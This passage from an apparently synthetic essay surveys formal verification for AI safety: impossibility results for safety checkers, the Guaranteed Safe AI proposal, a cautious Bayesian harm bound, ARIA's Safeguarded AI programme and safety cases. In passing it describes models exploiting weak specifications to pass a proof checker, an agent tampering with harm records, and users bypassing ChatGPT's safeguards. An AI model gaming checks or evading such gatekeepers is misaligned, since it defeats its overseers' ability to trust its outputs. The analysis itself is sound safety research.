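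The omitted programs are not necessarily large. For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs the program "look for a certificate that this rulebook approves me, and wipe the disk if you find one". If the rulebook approved it, it would wipe the disk, so a sound rulebook never approves it and the program never does any harm. Its code is longer than the rulebook's checker only by a fixed amount, which was under 1,000 characters in his examples. (He states similar results for the other rules. In the case of programs that answer every input, the search on input n has to stop after n attempts, which his proof leaves out.)

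### Time limits and random programs

If a program may run for only an hour, the gatekeeper can run it in a sandbox for an hour and see whether it tries to wipe the disk. No checker that finishes well before the hour is over can be correct for every program, because a program can run that checker on its own code and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Pérez-Acle built such programs for eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the whole period was right every time. The other seven, including ones that simulated half the period, searched the code for the forbidden instruction or tossed a coin, were always wrong about the program written against them. The theorem concerns checkers that must give a correct verdict on every program, though, and a checker that may answer "don't know" can be fast.

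A real computer has limited memory, so in principle every question about its programs has a computable answer. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it has not wiped the disk after 2^m steps, it has started to repeat itself and will never wipe the disk. With only 100 bits, this check can already take up to about 10³⁰ steps.

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs to see how often the problem arises by chance, with 200,000 programs for each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps caught all the unsafe ones of length 4 but missed 30.2 per cent of those of length 24. At 64 steps the test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and at 128 it missed none.

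This suggests that hard cases are rare among short random programs, but it is little evidence about programs an AI might write. The error counts also exclude every program whose true status Pérez-Acle's methods could not determine, and these may well be the hardest. A model rewarded whenever a checker accepts its program could learn to write hard cases, just as Tan's model learned to exploit weak specifications.

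One error in the confidentiality test persisted in longer runs. At every limit from 64 steps upwards, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on their length. At the longest limit, 4,096 steps, all 5,434 wrongly rejected programs published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds, so one list was longer than the other whenever the test stopped. A test that compared the lists only up to the end of the shorter one would accept these programs, but it would also accept a program that reveals its secret by no longer publishing.

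### Two other impossibility claims

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use a similar self-referring program to argue that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. In the simplest version, a system A evaluates whether programs always stop, and may output "don't know". The program g runs A on g itself. If A outputs that g stops, g runs forever, and otherwise g stops.

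If A is safe, it cannot output that g stops, because that output would make itself false. So g does stop. A person who trusts A can prove this by the same reasoning, but A can never output it, so A fails on a problem that a person can solve.

The proof is correct, but much depends on how it defines "safe" and "trusted". "Safe" means that the system never makes a false claim, so a system that always says "don't know" is safe, and so is one that gives accurate instructions for making a poison. "Trusted" means that people assume the system is safe. The person's proof uses this assumption, so it shows only that if A is safe, then g stops. Nothing in the argument prevents A from proving the same conditional statement, but A cannot announce that g stops without making g run forever.

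The definition of general intelligence is also very strict. The system must be able to solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution, so failing on g is enough to disqualify it. People would fail a similar test. If a program runs forever whenever Anna says that it stops, Anna cannot truthfully say that it stops, but her colleague can, and we would not usually conclude that the colleague is more intelligent. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns worst cases and that looser definitions may be enough in practice. They also argue that if A is extended to handle g, the extended system will have a problem program of its own.

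*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity, but its theorem does not show this. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that, for large enough n, a fixed proof system cannot prove the statement "this record complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n". This follows from Gregory Chaitin's earlier result that such a system cannot prove that the record's complexity is greater than n. The verifier may still be able to prove that the record complies. For example, if the policy is a speed limit of 30 km/h and the record is a long list of random speeds below 30, the list may be extremely complex, yet a verifier can certify it by checking each speed.

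### Admitting only programs that come with a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that AI systems, even ones nobody understands, should have to supply a gatekeeper with a safety proof for each action they recommend. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false mathematical statement. The gatekeeper refuses any action that comes without a proof, so it does not need to recognise every safe program or know whether a refused action was dangerous.

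Pérez-Acle's admission theorem states when this approach works. Let P be the set of permitted programs, O the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A those he actually admits. He needs

$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P$$

A gatekeeper who must always answer can achieve this if and only if some set A between O and P has a membership test that always finishes. If he may leave some programs undecided forever, it is enough that some procedure eventually confirms every member of A and never confirms anything else. The impossibility result applies if O contains every safe program, but the gatekeeper can admit all of O if it contains only programs written to be easy to prove safe.

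The Linux kernel checks eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside it, against fixed rules. A verifier admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless. In proof-carrying code, the programmer supplies the proof, and the user's computer only has to check it.

Moon and Varshney's guarantee is compatible with the rulebook theorem for the same reason. They wrote one program, the framework, so that they could prove it never emits a forbidden event. The proof holds for any model connected to the framework, so they do not need to judge the model or predict its actions.

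For a simple prohibition, such as never wiping the disk, every program that is in fact safe has a provably safe version with the same visible behaviour, although it may run more slowly. For example, a wrapper can run the Goldbach program and block any attempt to wipe the disk. The wrapped program is provably safe whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is true, the wrapper never blocks anything, so the wrapped program visibly does the same as the original. A similar wrapper works for confidentiality. It runs the program with the secret set to 0 and publishes only what that run publishes, which is what a compliant program would publish with the real secret.

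The response rule excludes more. Suppose a sound rulebook certifies programs that return a number for every input. We can list the certified programs as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on by trying all certificates. Now take the program that, on input n, runs pₙ on n and adds 1 to the result. It also returns a number for every input, but its result differs from that of each pₙ on input n, so no certified program computes the same function.

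Nobody is likely to need that program, but the rule could also exclude useful ones. A program that looks for mathematical proofs or plans delivery routes may finish on every request it receives, although nobody can prove that it always will. A time limit would make it provable that the program always stops, but the program would sometimes give up on a request it would otherwise have completed.

The loss also depends on how good the certifying methods are. Pérez-Acle examined all the machine models with three to five states. A rule that admitted only models without the forbidden operation would admit 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. More careful methods did better. In a separate test on all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions, they certified 98.2 per cent for safety, but for confidentiality only 42.6 per cent of the programs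 whose status he could settle.

Alfonseca and colleagues object that restricting the class of programs cannot help with superintelligence, because its programs will use general-purpose languages and take the state of the world as input. The first reason is weak, since engineers wrote the seL4 kernel in C, a general-purpose language, and proved it correct. The second is more serious, because proving that a program follows a rule like "cause no harm" requires a model of the environment that predicts what each action will lead to. Moon and Varshney avoid the need for such a model by stating rules about the actions themselves.

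A gatekeeper who insists on proof will therefore have most trouble with programs whose dangers do not lie in specific operations. For example, a wrapper can block harmful medical advice only if it can recognise that the advice is harmful. Without such a wrapper, the gatekeeper would have to refuse programs that write their own medical advice, and could admit only those that choose from a list of texts approved by doctors.

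## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI and its test at ARIA

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with a model of what their outputs would do, a formal definition of harm, and a way to prove that the outputs would not cause it. A gatekeeper could use these to judge an AI's medical advice, for example, with the model predicting how the advice would affect patients. The paper's 17 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Sanjit Seshia. Seshia's earlier scheme for verifying AI had matching parts. David Dalrymple also led a £59 million programme to put the idea into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government agency.

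### World model, specification and verifier

The environment model, which the paper calls a world model, describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces the guarantee, which can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does not, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier can check the AI's outputs one at a time.

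Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table lists some of these options, with their levels in brackets.

| Component | Lowest option | Some options in between | Highest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data (0) | a trained black-box simulator (1); causal models that experts have fully audited (3); models proved to be sound simplifications of physics (4) | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world (5) |
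| Safety specification | none (0) | ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets (2); handwritten rules for limited properties (3); logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts (4) | everything people might want in every context (7) |
| Verifier | no quantitative guarantee (0) | a standard set of tests (2); a search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6); a sound bound on the probability of failure (9) | the same, with a proof short enough for people to check (10) |

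A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high level for one component does not make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator applies only to the simulator. The verifier for the aircraft network was strong, apart from rounding errors, but the specification was at about level 3. Moon and Varshney's agent framework comes close to level 5 for its world model because their proof holds whatever the language model does, but its specification, like the aircraft network's, is a short list of handwritten rules.

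Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system can satisfy completely. An AI that controls a dam might have to keep the probability of a flood below one in a million per year. Once the probability is below that limit, the specification gives the AI no reason to lower it further. The CoastRunners agent, by contrast, could always earn more points by circling again.

### Specifying harm

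Suppose the specification requires that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about some cases even when they know all the facts. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways of dealing with this:

- The specification could forbid only advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but someone would need a reliable way to find out what it believes.
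- A program could learn a definition of harm from people's judgements. It would then face the ambiguity that affects rewards inferred from behaviour.
- The specification could use a stricter condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as having no incentive to influence the outside world.
- The verifier could use several definitions, or a probability distribution over them, so that it does not rely on a single one.
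- Engineers could specify only the behaviour of the whole system, as Seshia and colleagues advise for cars.

They also reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, and that better AI will help people write one, for example by finding cases where two candidate definitions differ. The second point is plausible, since AI agents found 80 faulty specifications in the CLEVER benchmark. The first shows only that other approaches share the difficulty, some to a lesser degree. A company testing a chatbot can ask doctors to judge each answer without defining harm, whereas a proof needs the definition in advance.

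### The stronger claim of Tegmark and Omohundro

*Provably safe systems*, by Tegmark and Omohundro, makes a stronger claim. Its subtitle calls such systems the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at least as good as a person's. Tegmark and Omohundro want a gatekeeper to require a proof for every action. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the plan, engineers would first prove from the laws of physics that simple sensors, memory devices and processors each meet their specifications. They would then combine these into larger systems with proofs of their own. The proofs must cover the hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. Devices would detect tampering and erase their secret keys.

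Dalrymple and colleagues include this plan among their options but do not depend on it. They accept bounds on probabilities, and want developers to use tests and other less demanding methods alongside proofs. They argue in their abstract that guaranteed safe AI is necessary, but later concede that it may not be the only way to get quantitative guarantees. For example, researchers might extract an understandable policy from a network and prove things about it directly.

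The modest version of guaranteed safe AI offers a bound that is only as reliable as the world model behind it, often for a system with a narrow task, while the strong version offers proofs about whatever a very capable AI does in the physical world.

### A bound that allows for several theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derived a bound on the probability of harm that can be used without knowing which world model is right. They compare the method to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If the members vote, the others may outvote her. If the committee always follows the member who predicts the most harm, its estimate is at least as high as hers, but one member with an absurdly high estimate could block everything. The method therefore uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories that remain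 reasonably plausible given the data.

The derivation assumes that the theories can be listed, that the true theory τ* is on the list with a prior probability P(τ*) above zero, and that the system updates the theories' probabilities by Bayes' rule. Each theory also gives a probability that an action causes harm.

Let w be the current probability of the true theory. Suppose the next observation z has probability p*(z) under the true theory and p̄(z) under the weighted average of all the theories. Bayes' rule multiplies w by p*(z)/p̄(z), so the expected value of 1/w after the observation is

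$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{w_{\text{new}}}\right]=\sum_{z:\,p^*(z)>0}p^*(z)\,\frac{1}{w}\,\frac{\bar p(z)}{p^*(z)}=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{z:\,p^*(z)>0}\bar p(z)\;\le\;\frac1w$$

So 1/w never rises on average. A positive quantity like this has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, just as a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20. In general, for any δ between 0 and 1, the following holds at all times t with probability at least 1 − δ:

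$$P(\tau^*\mid D_t)\;\ge\;\delta\,P(\tau^*)$$

where D_t is the data so far. Now choose a number α smaller than δP(τ*). Keep a theory in the set T_α if its current probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. This combined probability is at most 1, so the true theory stays in the set as long as the inequality above holds. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action a at every time,

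$$P(\text{harm}\mid a,\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in T_\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid a,\tau)$$

Suppose a robot will carry hot tea, and practises with cold water. Under three theories, it spills on 1, 10 and 50 per cent of trips respectively, and each has a prior probability of one third. With δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0167, so this example uses 0.016. The table shows what happens if the robot never spills during practice.

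| Trips without a spill | Probability of the 1% theory | Probability of the 10% theory | Probability of the 50% theory | Average risk over all theories | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 20% | 50% |
| 20 | 87% | 13% | about one in a million | 2.2% | 10% |
| 44 | 98.5% | 1.5% | almost zero | 1.1% | 1% |

If the owner accepts a 5 per cent risk, a guardrail that used the average would approve the robot after 20 trips, while the cautious one would approve it only after 44. By then the 10 per cent theory has dropped out of the set, because under that theory the robot would complete 44 trips without a spill only about 1 per cent of the time.

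Longer lists of theories need more data, but not much more. If there were a million equally likely theories, excluding the 10 per cent theory would take at most about 180 trips. A computer would also have to examine a million theories, which is a more serious problem when each one describes a large part of the world.

Another theory might be that the robot spills on 1 per cent of trips in an empty room, but on 60 per cent when a child is present. If the robot practises only in an empty room, this theory fits the data as well as the 1 per cent theory, so it stays in the set and the robot does not carry tea past children. This is a sensible response to underspecification, and developers who chose the best-performing retina network had no such safeguard. But a theory that the robot spills at full moon would also stay in the set and make the robot too cautious. Bengio and colleagues list this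 excessive caution first among their open problems. If no theory on the list accounts for children, the assumption that the list contains the true theory may be false, and the bound may be false too.

The method can also help with an agent that tampers with the records. Two theories may differ on whether harm counts when it happens or only when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, both fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues show that, if α is small enough, both are very likely to remain in the set until the recording first fails. If tampering is itself harmful under the true theory, a guardrail can therefore try to prevent the first attempt without having seen an example.

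They tested guardrails in 10,000 simulated games in which an agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and a reward above a fixed limit caused an explosion. There were 1,024 possible theories about the rewards. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. It rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average over all theories. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is about 90 per cent for α = 0.0001 and falls to zero at about α = 0.001, above which there is no guarantee.

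Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10 per cent per action. An agent that takes that risk 25 times has a 93 per cent chance of causing an explosion. Shields that limit the risk of each action have the same weakness. In larger problems, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and an agent might learn to find loopholes in those estimates. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for this.

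### Proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds object to guaranteed safe AI on the grounds that nobody can model the world well enough for such proofs, that the data needed to start a prediction are missing, and that proofs about DNA or people are not feasible. Nora Ammann and Steve Omohundro, who both contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, have defended the idea. The paper addresses each objection.

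Dalrymple and colleagues reply to concerns about the world model's accuracy that the model can include its own uncertainty. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a plan of n steps that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000, this lower bound is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but ten periods of 100 steps carry the same total risk as one period of 1,000, unless monitoring reveals in time that the model is wrong.

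They also reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. That is an advantage, because a regulator can dispute a written assumption. But they add that if nobody can model the world accurately enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all. Medicine suggests otherwise, since a trial with thousands of patients can give good evidence that a drug is safe without anyone modelling how it affects every organ.

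Their last reply is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This does not follow, because causing harm usually takes less knowledge than ruling it out, which requires considering every way the harm could happen rather than just one.

The objection about missing data would hold even if the laws in the model were perfect. Predicting how a drug will affect a patient would require knowing a great deal about the present state of her body. A proof can avoid the need for such knowledge by covering every starting state within a range, as Bak and Tran's did for the aircraft. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would also make the starting state easier to know by using hardware that reveals tampering. This works for a computer designed to have few possible states. For a human body, the range would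 have to be so wide that the verifier could hardly approve any treatment.

Whether the objection about DNA succeeds depends on what someone wants to prove. Following Tegmark and Omohundro, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers could prove, without any biology, that the machine checks every order against a list and refuses any match, but the list would not include undiscovered pathogens. In a more ambitious example, Dalrymple and colleagues want an AI to verify that the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit, using a model of how molecular structures cause disease. The objection succeeds in this case because no such model exists for arbitrary sequences.

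"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" concedes that it is doubtful whether a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. It proposes letting the model include every response a person might make and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal safety model for self-driving cars, does this by allowing the car ahead to brake at any rate up to a limit. Conversation has no such limit. If the model allows users to react to any message by hurting themselves, the verifier must reject every message. Somebody would have to justify excluding that reaction from the model.

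All three objections therefore apply to the strong version and to some of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, such as an AI doctor that relies on a model of the human body and an AI that stabilises the climate. They hardly affect the paper's proposal to have AI translate programs from C into Rust with a proof that both versions do the same thing. The world model there consists of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

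### ARIA's programme and the cancelled £18 million grant

ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with three areas: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a gatekeeper that checks its outputs.

ARIA funded 22 theory projects to define languages for world models, specifications and proofs. This is difficult partly because one system may combine digital controls, continuous motion and random events, which engineers usually describe with different mathematics. Nine application teams received funding in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply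 chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the team is working with industrial partners but does not report a guaranteed system in operation.

The machine-learning area was supposed to develop AI that could write the models and proofs. ARIA offered an £18 million grant for one organisation, with applications due by 1 October 2025, but cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He thought that many of the abilities he wanted to fund would soon appear in commercial models, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer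 suggested stopping the competition immediately.

ARIA later dropped the second phase of applications too, although existing projects could continue. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI to customers than an unrestricted chat service. But it concluded that events had disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

ARIA stopped because AI had advanced faster than expected and the plan no longer seemed the best use of the money, so these decisions are not evidence that the gatekeeper would have failed. But they mean that ARIA did not carry out the planned test of the proposal's most ambitious part, a general method for guaranteeing what an AI does in the physical world.

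### The new thesis

Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and he became a technical adviser. In May 2026 Ammann set out the new plan, which runs until the end of 2027. She gives two reasons for the change in *Safeguarded AI*. Faster progress in AI led ARIA to move the £18 million to the mathematical tools, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by having AI agents produce verified software, hardware and control systems.

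The new tools are meant to handle proofs much larger than any that people have written. Agents would work on many parts of a proof in parallel, and a database would accept a theorem only with a proof. For systems controlled by neural networks, agents would look for certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. One example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. If the number falls at every step, the system settles down. The argument that Euclid's algorithm must stop used the sum x + y in a similar way.

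In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple argued that a trusted proof checker gives feedback that is much harder for an AI to exploit than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true of the checker, but the specification is easier to exploit. The model that Tan trained with Dafny's verifier learned to return 0 for the cowbell problem, and its proofs were valid.

Ammann's thesis recognises this problem. As AI takes over more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must therefore understand and check carefully. Her plans include

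- tools that help people state their goals and requirements, even when their knowledge is incomplete or spread among several organisations
- tools for auditing specifications, which would show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions
- displays that direct people's attention to the decisions they need to make
- monitors that compare a running system's observations with its world model and report safety-relevant anomalies.

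An auditing tool of this kind could have shown the owner of the ladder program that its specification accepted zero new rungs as an answer for any ladder. The plan is therefore sensible, but a tool can only show people what a specification permits. People still have to notice when this is not what they want, and they may be judging the work of many fast-working agents.

People may also disagree about what a specification should require, such as how low the probability of a blackout in a power grid must be. Hospitals may want a very low limit, while households may accept a higher one in exchange for cheaper electricity. Ammann wants to develop ways for such groups to discuss acceptable risks, and formulas for combining their preferences, even when those preferences are only partly known. A proof can show whether the controller respects the limit they agree on, but not what that limit should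 be.

She also leaves open how much the method will depend on the AI that does the work. A checker would reject a dishonest agent's false proofs, but the agents also help write the models and specifications, where dishonesty could do more damage. One of the programme's open questions is whether leading models will remain reasonably easy to steer through 2030.

### Cybersecurity first

ARIA chose cybersecurity as the first application of the new plan. Ammann cites the HACMS programme, which used the verified seL4 kernel, as evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. AI could make such proofs easier to produce, but it is also making attacks easier. In its call for proposals, ARIA argues that attackers have an advantage because they need only one chain of weaknesses that works, whereas defenders must secure every entry point. A proof helps defenders because it covers every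 input an attacker could choose. Software also avoids much of the difficulty with world models, since a program's behaviour depends on code and hardware that people designed.

Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these connections once used dedicated wires and now use the internet. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* announced £20 million for ambitious projects of this sort.

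By early December 2026, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware that people use. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA had reported no results on its programme page by then, so it is too early to say whether AI makes such proofs practical at this scale.

ARIA was also inviting more teams to apply. They will work in eight-week periods and must state what their proofs assume about attackers and the environment. A separate partner will then attack each verified system, which is a good way to test what the proofs leave out. For example, if the attackers get in by changing a chip's voltage, the team will know that its hardware model was wrong.

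### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case does not have to derive safety from a formal specification. For a chatbot, it might combine test results, incident records, limits on who may use the model and a plan for switching it off. Each item makes it more likely that the chatbot is safe enough, but together they do not prove it.

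Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers to present safety cases, but quantitative ones. In their simplest example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is slightly optimistic, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. The estimate also becomes unreliable if other drivers get more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

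A safety case can go further by breaking a failure down into its causes, such as two detectors missing the same malicious request. It then needs evidence that the detectors rarely fail together, as with the car's cameras and lidar. Even persuasive evidence can leave a large gap. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

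For all its gaps, a safety case can address dangers that nobody knows how to formalise, such as harmful medical advice.

A proof can also be one step in a safety case. A company that sells a verified firewall could use the proof to show that the code follows its rules, and the results of attempted attacks to support its assumptions about the hardware. Ammann hopes that regulators will accept verified components in this way. They would need good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system they are assessing, since a proof about last year's version of the firewall may not hold for the version a power station has just installed.
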